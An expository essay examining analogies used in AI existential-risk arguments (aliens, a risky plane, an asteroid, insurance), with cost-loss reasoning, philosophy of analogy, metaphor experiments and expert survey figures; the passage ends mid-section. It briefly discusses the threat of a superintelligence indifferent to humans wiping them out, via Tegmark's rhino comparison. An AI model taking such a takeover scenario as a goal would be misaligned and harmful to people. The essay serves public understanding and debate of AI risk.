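# Analogies That Recommend a Response to Uncertain AI Risk

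## Four analogies and the choices they recommend

Writers often compare artificial intelligence (AI) with something more familiar. Some comparisons explain how AI works, such as likening an artificial neural network to a brain. In a decision-guiding analogy, the writer uses the comparison to show how one should act or what attitude to take, without making any claim about how AI works. The writer starts from a situation in which nearly everyone agrees on what to do (the source case), points out its likeness to a disputed situation (the target case, here the development of advanced AI), and asks the reader to apply the judgement about the first (the verdict) to the second.

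Four such analogies recur in arguments about AI risk: a message from approaching aliens, a plane that may crash, an asteroid heading for Earth, and an insurance policy. The people who use them mostly worry about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. They fear it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects.

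### Where the four comparisons come from

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells the alien story as an exchange of emails. A superior alien civilization writes to humanity at a United Nations address, "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30-50 years", and gets an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell first presented the idea, without the emails, to an audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London in November 2013. He asked them to imagine the pandemonium such a warning would cause, and contrasted it with the feeble response to the prospect of superintelligent AI.

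An earlier printed version appeared on 1 May 2014 in an *Independent* article by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. In it, aliens say they will arrive in "a few decades", and humanity tells them to call when they get here. In the 2019 version, humanity is out of the office. Hawking and colleagues were complaining that little serious research went into the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named. Russell later updated the story. In March 2023 he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he told TIME that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of that month.

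The plane analogy dates from the same month. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin (2023) open *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, a *New York Times* essay of 24 March, by asking whether the reader would board an airliner if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it. The figures match those in a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Harris and Raskin (2023) had already used the comparison on 9 March in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a talk to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco.

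A month after the essay, on 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) applied the same survey's figures to an asteroid in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. If half of all astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, Tegmark wrote, one would expect humanity to launch a mission to deflect it. Tegmark, who co-wrote with Hawking in 2014, took his title from a 2021 satirical film in which scientists have a workable plan for deflecting an asteroid but cannot get anyone to carry it out. The article lists excuses ("There is no asteroid", "It won't hit us for a long time") and answers each in turn.

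Insurance is the loosest of the four analogies, closer to a figure of speech than a story. A household pays a premium against a fire it does not expect, and similarly a society should give something up now to protect itself against an AI disaster it thinks unlikely. Russell uses the word "insure" in a passage of his 2019 book that *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes at length. AI researchers had written in a report that superhuman robots were probably impossible, and Russell replied, "We cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity". He was rejecting one policy, hoping that the technology will fail, but he named neither a premium nor a payout, so anyone who wants to use the comparison has to supply both.

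### Supporting a fact and supporting a response

Russell uses the alien analogy to argue that decades of warning call for a response, whoever is coming. He points out two differences between the cases: superintelligent AI is much more likely to arrive than aliens are, and people have some say over it. These differences would weaken his case if he were using aliens as evidence of what AI is like. But his argument is about the attitude to take toward a warning, so he can accept many differences without giving it up.

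Russell's own timeline is much longer than the thirty to fifty years in the aliens' email. In *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson quotes it as "say eighty years".

The same analogy can recommend a response or support a factual claim. In 80,000 Hours' *Max Tegmark on how a 'put-up-or-shut-up' resolution led him to work*, a podcast interview, Tegmark also talks about planes, this time to dispute the belief that people must understand how the brain works before they can build a machine smarter than themselves. He says engineers took about a century longer to work out how birds fly than to build another kind of flying machine. His conclusion is about what engineers can build before they understand nature's version, and no advice follows directly from it. Someone who disagreed would argue that intelligence differs from flight in a relevant way, perhaps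 because a machine can achieve it only by working as the brain does.

That reply would not work against the plane analogy in the *New York Times*, because Harari and his co-authors are not making a point about aerodynamics. A critic would have to argue that the engineers' estimate deserves little weight, that staying at the gate has greater downsides than the analogy implies, or that passengers cannot stay at the gate.

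Tegmark uses both kinds of analogy in a single article. After using the asteroid to argue for a response, he turns to the West African black rhino, which humans drove to extinction without hating it, because they were smarter and had other plans for its habitat and horns. The rhino shows that greater competence combined with different goals can be enough to wipe out a species, even without malice. Russell's chimpanzees also support a factual claim, that it means something to call one species smarter than another. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, yet they survive only because humans let them. The asteroid can't show what the rhino shows, since an asteroid has no goals or intelligence. It also gives no reason to believe that superintelligence would be dangerous, because the analogy assumes the danger. To persuade a reader who doubts the danger, an argument would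 need the rhino or, better, some direct evidence about AI.

A good factual analogy may change one's estimate of the probability of disaster, whereas a decision-guiding analogy recommends what to do given an estimate.

In practice writers slide from one to the other. Harari and his co-authors open the last paragraph of their essay with "We have summoned an alien intelligence", where "alien" describes AI itself as powerful, strange and poorly understood. New Statesman (2026) does much the same when it says the aliens people now fear are "of our own making" and imagines a superintelligence indifferent to the species that invented it. It is fair to ask whether AI really is as these sentences describe it, though that would not be a fair question about the email exchange. The image alone does not settle which use is meant, so the reader has to look at what the writer concludes from the comparison.

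### A rule for deciding when a precaution is worth its cost

All four analogies recommend a precaution, which means giving something up now to make a possible disaster less likely or less bad. In everyday life, there is a simple way to check such a recommendation.

Suppose that a fire would do $300,000 of damage to a house, and that over the years its owner expects to keep it the chance of such a fire is 1 percent. A $1,000 sprinkler would cut that chance to 0.5 percent. The expected loss, which is the probability of the loss times its size, is $3,000 without the sprinkler and $1,500 with it. The owner pays $1,000 to save $1,500 on average, and should buy it. This is the cost-loss rule: take a precaution when the drop in probability times the loss exceeds the cost of the precaution. In symbols, with p₀ for the probability of disaster without the precaution, p₁ for the probability with it,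 L for the loss and C for the cost, the condition is

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

The owner breaks even if the spending lowers the probability of the loss by the cost divided by the loss, which here is 1,000 / 300,000, or about 0.33 percentage points. If the probability falls by less than that, the money is better spent elsewhere.

If the sprinkler halves the risk of fire, buying it makes sense when the risk without it is above 0.67 percent, because half of that is the required reduction of 0.33 percentage points. This threshold is the break-even probability, the level of risk at which two options (here, buying and not buying) are equally good. An owner who is unsure whether the risk is 1 percent or 3 percent doesn't need to find out, because both are above the threshold.

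The rule depends on the probability of the disaster, the size of the loss, the cost of the precaution, and how much the precaution reduces the probability. People tend to forget the last of these. The rule multiplies the loss by the drop in probability, so a high risk alone does not justify spending anything. Even if a house has a 10 percent chance of burning down, its owner has no reason to buy a sprinkler with no water supply, while a cheap device that works can be worth buying even when the risk is small. Knowing that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction is therefore not enough to decide what to do. The probability alone seems to be enough in the plane story because refusing to board removes the passenger's whole risk of dying in that crash and appears to mean only missing a trip.

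Two further questions, when to act and who is able to act, are missing from the rule entirely. The table shows what each comparison supplies on all six points.

| | Aliens | Plane | Asteroid | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Arrival certain, harm left open | 10 percent, according to half the engineers | At least 10 percent, according to half the astronomers | Low |
| Loss | Not stated | Everyone on board | Human extinction | The house |
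| Cost of the precaution | Not stated | Not stated; presumably a missed trip | Not stated | The premium |
| Effect of the precaution | Not stated | Removes the passenger's risk | Deflects the asteroid, if the mission works | Pays after the loss |
| When to act | 30 to 50 years' notice | At the gate | No date | Before the fire |
| Who acts | Humanity, at one email address | The passenger | Humanity | The householder |

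Of the four analogies, only insurance includes a price for the precaution. In the other three, the cost hardly seems to matter, which is a large part of why their recommendations are so easy to accept. Whether cost matters for AI depends on the precaution, and the people who draw these analogies have different ones in mind. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors wanted more research and more thought about what could be done. Harari and his co-authors want AI released no faster than societies can safely absorb it, so that institutions have time to adapt, and they point to the safety checks that drug companies must pass before selling a medicine. Tegmark defends a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released the month before. A few research grants and an industry-wide pause differ enormously in cost, and probably in effect too, so agreeing that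 one would answer the aliens or stay off the plane does not help to choose between them.

The size of the loss is less settled than it looks in the table, at least for the plane. Harris and Raskin told their San Francisco audience that they had not come to talk about an "AGI apocalypse", in which an AI that outperforms people at everything improves itself and destroys them, though they called it a real concern. They spent much of the talk on nearer-term problems, such as voice cloning, fraud, and the difficulty of regulating a technology once society depends on it. The crash in their analogy stands for extinction, but a listener who came away worried mainly about cloned voices would have to enter a far smaller loss in the rule and might reach a different answer.

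Timing is easy to decide for the sprinkler because the owner can have it working within days, long before any likely fire. It is harder when the work may take decades, as Russell shows with his own asteroid analogy. He asks whether anyone would wait until 2068 to start if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. Russell's asteroid is certain to hit that year unless someone stops it, and he uses it to answer the doubt that it is time to begin. Tegmark's asteroid has a probability of hitting but no date, and he uses it to answer the doubt that the risk is large enough to bother with.

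The homeowner also needs nobody's agreement, since the same person pays for the sprinkler, installs it and benefits from it. The alien email is likewise addressed to "humanity", as though one person or body could answer for everyone. Harari and his co-authors, and Tegmark, recognize that AI is different in this respect. Harari and his co-authors write that technology companies are racing to put all of humanity on the plane, so an individual passenger cannot choose to stay behind. Tegmark says of the companies themselves, "No player can pause alone."

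## How a judgement about one case carries over to another

A reader can agree to stay off the plane in the *New York Times* essay and still ask what that has to do with AI. Getting from one to the other takes an argument in four steps:

1. In the source case, an act is right because of certain features of the situation.
2. The target case has those features.
3. No difference between the cases defeats the verdict.
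4. So the corresponding act is right in the target case.

A teacher gives one student an extra week for an essay because of a death in the family, and then another student who has lost a relative asks for the same. Fairness seems to require a second extension, even though one essay is about Keats and the other about chemistry. But it would matter if the second student had already had three extensions for the same essay. A difference between two cases stops a judgement from carrying over when, as here, it removes or outweighs the reason for the act.

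In *Analogies and Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1989) calls arguments like the teacher's a priori analogies and distinguishes them from inductive ones. People use an inductive analogy to predict one fact from another, as when someone expects a new car to run for fifteen years because their last car, of the same model, did. They use an a priori analogy to test whether a person's judgements are consistent. In a later chapter, *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument*, Govier suggests that a question is a priori if people have to settle it by thinking about concepts, criteria, meaning and significance.

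### Why the source case can be invented

The car buyer needs a real car that lasted fifteen years, because an imaginary one is no evidence of how cars wear. The teacher could decide by asking what she would do for an imaginary student with the same trouble, and her answer would commit her as firmly as an answer about a real student. Freeman (2013), in *Govier's A Priori Analogy and Ground Adequacy*, describes the source case in arguments like the teacher's as imagined. It shares certain properties with the case at issue and has a further property that clearly follows from them, so, other things being equal, the case at issue has that further property too.

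Tegmark's remark about birds and flying machines was inductive, so it would fail if nobody had ever built an aircraft. The plane argument works even if no engineer has ever given an airliner a 10 percent chance of crashing, as long as the reader is sure what to do if one did.

A writer who invents a case can also choose its details, whereas a real case would include some that are inconvenient for the argument. The passenger in the essay, for example, has no urgent reason to travel, and the reader is unlikely to imagine one.

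The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same relations hold among different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. The two cases can therefore differ in origin and mechanism. In the plane story, the relations are between a person, a danger, and a choice that would avoid it. Varying the details shows which ones matter. A sensible passenger stays at the gate whether the danger comes from ice, bad wiring or a saboteur, so the judgement does not depend on what would cause the crash. If every passenger had a parachute that was certain to work, the chance of a crash would still be 10 percent, but the argument for staying behind would be much weaker, because it depended on everyone dying.

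The mechanism of failure can matter indirectly, because engineers base their estimates on what they know about how planes fail. A critic may doubt that AI researchers know anything comparable about AI.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha defines analogical arguments more broadly, as arguments that cite accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they are alike in some further way. He says that such arguments are generally but not always inductive, so his definition can include Govier's other kind. Bartha also separates the heuristic use of analogies, to suggest ideas worth pursuing, from their justificatory use, to support a conclusion. Someone who brings up the plane only to get a complacent audience thinking is using it heuristically, and has to defend much less than someone who says it shows that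 AI development should slow down.

### Looking for a defeating difference

The hardest premise to establish is that no difference between the two cases stops the judgement from carrying over. Few readers dispute the judgement about the first case, and shared features are easy to find because a vague enough description ("a serious danger that someone could avoid") fits almost anything. But the premise about differences covers everything that the description leaves out, which nobody can list in full.

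The more vaguely a writer describes the shared features, the more easily the target case fits them, but the more differences the description leaves out. If the writer adds details, such as a known probability, an alternative that sacrifices little and a single person with the power to choose, the description leaves out fewer differences, but it becomes harder to show that AI has all of these features.

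In practice, the person who offers an analogy and the critic share the work of dealing with the problem. Freeman quotes Govier's outline of the argument, in which the source case and the target case have the same features, the source case has a further one, and the target case therefore has it too. Freeman would add the qualifier "ceteris paribus" ("other things being equal") to the outline. The person who offers the analogy can then assert it provisionally, and a critic has to name something that is not equal. Because any two cases differ in countless ways, the critic also has to show that the difference matters. A good test is to add the difference to the source case and see whether the verdict changes. For example, a critic might object that AI is software and a plane is a machine. That objection fails because a passenger would be no happier to board if the 10 percent risk came from the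 plane's software.

The best-known moral argument of this kind is in the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971). Thomson asks the reader to imagine waking up attached to a famous violinist. He has a fatal kidney ailment, and only the reader has the right blood type to help, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped the reader and plugged the violinist's circulatory system into the reader's kidneys. Unplugging him now would kill him, but he will recover if the reader stays attached for nine months. Most people judge that the reader may unplug him, though staying would be generous.

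No such society exists, and a concert violinist has little in common with a fetus, but in both cases a person with a right to life can survive only by using someone else's body. The philosopher David Boonin (1997) states Thomson's thesis as the claim that abortion could be permissible even if every fetus is a person and every person has a right to life. She concludes that one argument against abortion fails, which is a weaker claim than that abortion is permissible in general.

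Critics pointed to differences between the two cases. TheCollector's *Judith Jarvis Thomson*, an introduction to her argument, raises the objection that the kidnapping makes the case comparable only to pregnancies that result from rape. The Madison Catholic Herald (2014) likewise presents the violinist as an argument about pregnancy after sexual assault. TheCollector adds that it may matter who disconnects the violinist, since a doctor who does it might be a murderer, while the kidnapped person seems to be acting in something closer to self-defense.

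Thomson answered the worry about kidnapping with another invented case. Someone opens a window to air a stuffy room, knowing that burglars exist, and a burglar climbs in. It would be absurd to say that he may stay because she voluntarily opened the window. It would be even more absurd if she had fitted bars to the windows and he had got in through a defect in one of them. This new source case adds the feature that the violinist story lacked, a voluntary act with a known risk, and the verdict still holds. A critic can reply that a burglar is a wrongdoer who will survive being sent away, and a fetus is neither. The dispute then moves to another difference, and no rule of logic determines when it must end.

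Differences can also strengthen a verdict. A critic who objected that superintelligent AI is likelier to arrive than Russell's aliens would be helping him.

### Does the argument need a general principle?

The plane argument becomes a simple deduction if we read into the essay the general principle that nobody should ever accept a 10 percent chance of death. It then follows that nobody should board the plane or accept the same chance from AI. But this reading makes the argument easy to refute, because the principle is false. A lifeboat crew, for example, may rightly take such a risk to reach a sinking ship.

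Govier (1989) opposes adding missing premises of this kind, because the person who compares two cases may have no general principle in mind. Another way to make the argument deductive is to add only the conditional "if one should refuse the plane, one should refuse this way of developing AI". The lifeboat case is not a counterexample to that premise, but the premise just restates the point in dispute.

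The philosopher Bruce Waller argued that a priori analogies are deductive, and that the audience has to work out the principle behind them. In reply, Govier (2002) agreed that finding the principle takes real thought, and that people can then recast the argument as a deduction. The two philosophers disagree about whether the principle was part of the original argument.

The disagreement affects what counts as a good objection to the plane analogy. On Govier's view, the lifeboat crew does not refute the essay, because the essay never claims that all such risks are wrong. A defender need only deny that developing AI is like a rescue. But without any principle, it is hard to say why one difference matters and another does not. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposes that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that can be generalized. Boonin supplies one for Thomson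 when he treats pregnancy as a case of Good Samaritanism, which covers costly help that the other person needs but has no right to. The cost-loss rule could do the same for the plane. It explains why parachutes matter and ice does not, and it permits the lifeboat crew to set out. Anyone who accepts the rule could apply it directly to AI, and the plane would then be useful mainly as a reminder of why the rule seems right.

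### The premises behind the plane

Harari and his co-authors state little more than the opening question and the survey result. A reader who moves from the plane to a conclusion about AI has to accept all of the following:

1. A passenger should refuse to board if half the engineers who built the plane give it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone.
2. The passenger should refuse because the chance is large, everyone would die, the engineers know the plane, and refusing removes the passenger's risk at the price of a missed trip.
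3. Half of the AI researchers surveyed gave a similar chance of a similar disaster.
4. Those researchers can judge the danger of advanced AI about as well as engineers can judge the danger of their plane.
5. The AI disaster would be at least as bad for the people affected as a crash would be for the passengers.
6. There is something people could do about AI that corresponds to refusing to board, and it would remove most of the risk.
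7. Doing it would cost little compared with the loss that it might prevent.
8. Some person or body is able to do it, and has the standing to decide on behalf of everyone at risk.
9. There is still time for it to work.
10. No other difference between the cases defeats the verdict.

From these it follows that the person or body in question should do whatever corresponds to refusing.

It isn't obvious what refusing to board corresponds to in the case of AI. Taken literally, it might mean never building advanced AI, but Harari and his co-authors ask for a slower release so that institutions can adapt. A closer match would be a passenger who waits at the gate while engineers inspect the plane. Waiting has different downsides from canceling the trip and affects the risk differently, so anyone who changes the act has to re-examine the premises about downsides and risk.

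Most of the items on the list are matters of fact. In a commentary on Govier, the philosopher Marcello Guarini observes that at least some of the analogies she calls a priori have a strong empirical dimension, and the plane analogy fits his description well. A reader can work out by reflection whether to board and why, but not how good AI researchers are at forecasting, what would be lost in a pause, or whether any government could enforce one. A reader may therefore judge the source case correctly and still be wrong about AI.

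Someone can reject one of these premises without thinking that AI is safe, just as a homeowner can turn down a sprinkler with no water supply without thinking that the house is fireproof.

### What analogies do for policymakers

The discussion so far has assumed a reader with time to examine premises. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American officials who decided to intervene in Vietnam, who had less time. Scholars disagreed about whether leaders think with historical analogies or use them to justify decisions they have already made. Drawing on interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, Khong argues that leaders use analogies to process information as well as to justify policies.

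In *Analogies at War*, Khong lists six tasks that an analogy can help a policymaker perform. It can help them define the situation, assess the stakes, and find a possible response. It can also help them predict how well each option will work, judge whether it is morally right, and identify its dangers.

Three analogies mattered most in Khong's account. Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, suggested that giving way to an aggressor brings a bigger war later. The Korean War suggested escalating gradually. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, was a warning against intervening at all, but it had less influence. Officials considering the same country could thus reach opposite recommendations by starting from different source cases. The book also describes this kind of reasoning as dangerous because people choose analogies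 for surface similarities, stick with them, and ignore evidence that doesn't fit.

The Munich analogy combines Govier's two kinds of analogy. It contains a verdict, that appeasement was wrong, and a prediction, that concessions lead to more aggression. The prediction needs support from the real events of 1938, and one case provides little. *Another Munich crisis?*, an article in The Strategist, finds a weakness in policymaking by analogy itself, but grants that leaders in a crisis may have only history to go on.

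The plane analogy also performs most of the tasks Khong lists, although it is hypothetical rather than historical. A reader who accepts it treats AI as a decision made before departure, with everyone's life at stake and refusing to board as the obvious option. The reader may then accept the premises about timing and the downsides of refusing without anyone having defended them. If the reader instead pictured an aircraft already in the air, refusing to board would not be an option.

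### Experiments on comparisons and choices

Archives leave some doubt about whether an analogy shaped a decision, since an official who had already decided on war would also have found it convenient to cite Munich. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same scenario.

In *Seeing the past in the present*, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich (1981) asked people for advice on an invented international crisis. Some read a version with cues to the Second World War, and others read one with cues to Vietnam. The cues had no bearing on the right policy, but they shifted the advice people gave. The result suggests that a source case can influence a choice without anyone arguing that it is relevant. In terms of the four steps, people carried a verdict over without checking whether the features that justified it were present in the new case.

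*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes a better-known set of experiments. The researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city, and the rest read that it was "a virus infecting" it. A later verb matched the metaphor, with crime either lurking in every neighborhood or plaguing it. Both versions gave the same statistics. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Among those who gave a usable answer, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, against 56 percent of the virus group. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools or less poverty. When the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3 percent pointed to the metaphor, and most chose the statistics.

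Four further experiments, all online, tested how this worked. In the first, the two versions of the report differed by one word, "beast" or "virus", and the gap among 253 participants was about the same, 71 percent against 54 percent. Next, Thibodeau and Boroditsky removed the metaphor from the report and asked people to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading it. The gap disappeared, at 64 and 65 percent, which suggests that the word has an effect only when people apply it to crime. In another experiment, 178 people chose a topic to investigate before giving advice. Forty percent of the beast group chose the police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. The metaphor made no detectable difference when it came in the report's last sentence instead of its first. The researchers concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people understand what they read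 afterwards.

They also reported that the metaphor moved answers by 18 to 22 percentage points in two of the online experiments, while Republicans differed from other participants by about 8 points. If that is right, a single word can affect answers more than party loyalty does. Other researchers soon tested this claim.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found three weaknesses in the design and tried to correct them. Nobody had read a version without a metaphor, so they added one in which crime was simply "a problem". The rest of the report contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might reinforce either metaphor, so they wrote another text without those phrases. Nobody had measured people's views before they read the report, so in two experiments they asked for views both before and after reading.

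They ran four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants, and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of the top two were enforcement policies. In the largest experiment, the average was 1.05 when crime was described as a beast, 1.09 when it was described as a virus and 1.10 when it was described simply as a problem. That experiment's size matters because each of the first three had less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small effect. Reading about crime did shift opinion, whichever version people read. The average rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 after it in the first experiment, and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the second.

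In these experiments, Steen and colleagues followed up a later study, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, rather than exactly repeating the 2011 experiment, in which students wrote their own proposals. In the later study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found an effect even when people chose from a list of policies. The dispute came to center on one item on that list, neighborhood watch programs.

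Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the meaning of the neighborhood watch item had changed. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), 35 people in an earlier survey had given it an average of 59. In 2014, 242 people gave it an average of 37. They reclassified the item as reform, reanalyzed the largest of the Dutch team's experiments, and reported that the metaphor did have an effect. Recoding data after a null result deserves some suspicion, even with a survey to support it. The paper's new experiments are better evidence. One, with 526 participants, kept all five policies. The other, with 521, offered only street patrols or school reform, so the disputed item could not affect the result. They report that the metaphor also influenced people's choices in that experiment.

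Christmann and Göhring (2016) returned to the original open question in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. They analyzed answers from 115 participants and called the result a successful replication. The beast group proposed enforcement more often, with a p-value of 0.034 on a one-sided test, which would be about 0.07 on the usual two-sided test. That analysis also left out the 26 percent of participants whose answers mixed the two approaches equally, and the difference was not significant when the researchers included them. The study is therefore only weak support for the original finding. Together, the crime experiments make it plausible that a metaphor can change people's advice, but the effect is probably smaller and less reliable than the first results suggested.

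It is also uncertain how far findings about a single word apply to the plane analogy. Most of the students who read about Addison did not notice the metaphor as an influence. Harari and his co-authors put their analogy in the opening question and ask readers to think about it, which gives readers a better chance to object. But the plane analogy already includes a judgement about what to do, while someone who reads that crime is a beast still has to decide how to respond to a beast.

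The dispute over Addison shows that a fair test of the plane analogy would need to separate its effect from the effect of reading about extinction. The essay might make people more worried about AI just by mentioning extinction, as the Dutch team's participants favored enforcement after reading any version of the crime report. Researchers could compare the plane with a plain statement of the survey result, but the two would differ in more than the analogy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky make this objection to the neutral version of the crime report, arguing that "problem" also differs from "beast" in vividness and emotional force.

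A better experiment might keep the plane in every version and change a detail that applies only to the plane, such as whether another flight leaves an hour later. That detail affects whether a passenger should board but gives no information about AI. If it also changed people's advice about AI, they would be carrying over their judgement about the plane without checking whether the reasons for it also apply to AI.

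## Where the ten percent comes from

Harari and his co-authors took the plane's 10 percent from a survey by AI Impacts, a research project that has polled AI researchers since 2016. They write that the survey covered over 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something comparably bad. The survey does contain such a figure, but most of the 700 were never shown the question it comes from.

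### The survey behind the plane

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Some worked at leading companies, but publication was the only requirement. AI Impacts received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17 percent. The questionnaire took around 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses".

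For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was given a median probability of 5 percent and a mean of 14 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least a 10 percent chance, and 25 percent gave it zero.

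AI Impacts also asked some of the respondents one of two more direct questions. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or disempower it just as severely and permanently. The median of the 149 answers was 5 percent. The second question replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median of the 162 answers was 10 percent.

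The sentence in the *New York Times* fits only the second question, about extinction through losing control of AI. That is one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than extinction from AI in general, yet it got the higher estimate. AI Impacts suggests that this may be noise, since different people answered each question, or may reflect a known tendency to find a specific story more believable than a general one. If the essay had used the general question, its figure for the passenger's risk would have been 5 percent.

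Neither question specified a time frame, so a researcher who answered 10 percent may have been thinking of the next decade or the next three centuries. A 10 percent chance of a crash, by contrast, is a chance of dying today.

### Two later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 responded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered the general extinction question, with a median of 5 percent again and a mean of 16.2 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

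The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the findings, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent and that the mean was 18.3 percent. Of the 1,489 answers across three versions of the question, 51 percent gave at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Harari and his co-authors' sentence therefore describes the fourth survey better than the one they cited.

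The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. The 51 percent who gave at least a 10 percent chance are about 760 people, just under 4 percent of those invited. The people who didn't respond may think the same, but nobody knows. To keep worried researchers from answering more often than others, the project hides the topic in the invitation, pays people to take part and sends many reminders, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. These steps should reduce bias in who opens the survey, but they can't correct for who publishes at these venues. The survey team thinks that researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

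Other critics question what the answers mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the extinction question is framed. A participant in the online discussion *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* points out that few of the 2023 respondents had thought at length about AI's long-term effects. The researchers who ran that survey warned that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

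The 2024 respondents also did not draw the conclusion that the plane analogy recommends. When asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. In the analogy's terms, half the engineers gave the plane a 10 percent chance of crashing, and a third of all the engineers wanted it to leave sooner. The respondents may expect great benefits, doubt that slowing down would help, or not take their own numbers very seriously.

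### What half the experts' answers imply

If exactly half of a group of experts put a risk at 10 percent or more, the arithmetic mean of the whole group's estimates can be anywhere from 5 percent to almost 55 percent. It is 5 percent if that half all answer 10 percent and the rest answer zero, and almost 55 percent if that half are certain of disaster and the rest answer just under 10 percent. The result also depends on the kind of average used. If 50 experts answer 10 percent and another 50 answer 0.1 percent, the arithmetic mean is (10 + 0.1) / 2, or about 5 percent, while the geometric mean is √(10 × 0.1), or 1 percent.

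The arithmetic mean suits a reader who thinks that one group is right but cannot tell which. If the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent, the overall chance of disaster is about 5 percent, which is the figure to enter in the cost-loss rule. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks that every expert is estimating the same quantity and is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and a quarter of the answers to the five-outcome question in 2022 were zero.

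Researchers' answers are spread out rather than split into two camps. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles for the December 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent, with some answers as high as 100. The very high answers pull the mean well above the median. Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything", which leaves non-experts without the consensus that would normally justify trusting it.

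### How aircraft engineers arrive at a number

To assess an airliner's safety, engineers first use tests and service records to find how often parts such as pumps and sensors fail, and work out which combinations of failures would bring the plane down. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion flight hours. The calculation is wrong if one cause can disable both, so engineers also look for shared wiring, shared software and shared maintenance errors.

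Regulators in the United States and Europe expect any single type of catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They based this target on the accident record. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that a plane might have a hundred different catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

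The method depends on its assumptions. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019. The safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly if a flight-control system malfunctioned. But engineers learn from such crashes, and they have decades of flights to check their estimates against.

Worldwide, the risk of dying on a commercial flight has recently been about one in 10 million per boarding. Ten percent is about a million times that, and about 10 million times the allowance for a single type of catastrophic failure on a ten-hour flight. An engineer who gave a certified airliner a 10 percent chance of crashing would mean that something had gone badly wrong, and could name the part likely to fail.

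### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

AI researchers have no comparable record to work from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) build their argument on this lack in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The two computer scientists argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to them, though they do not object to forecasting itself. They go through the ways someone might justify such a number.

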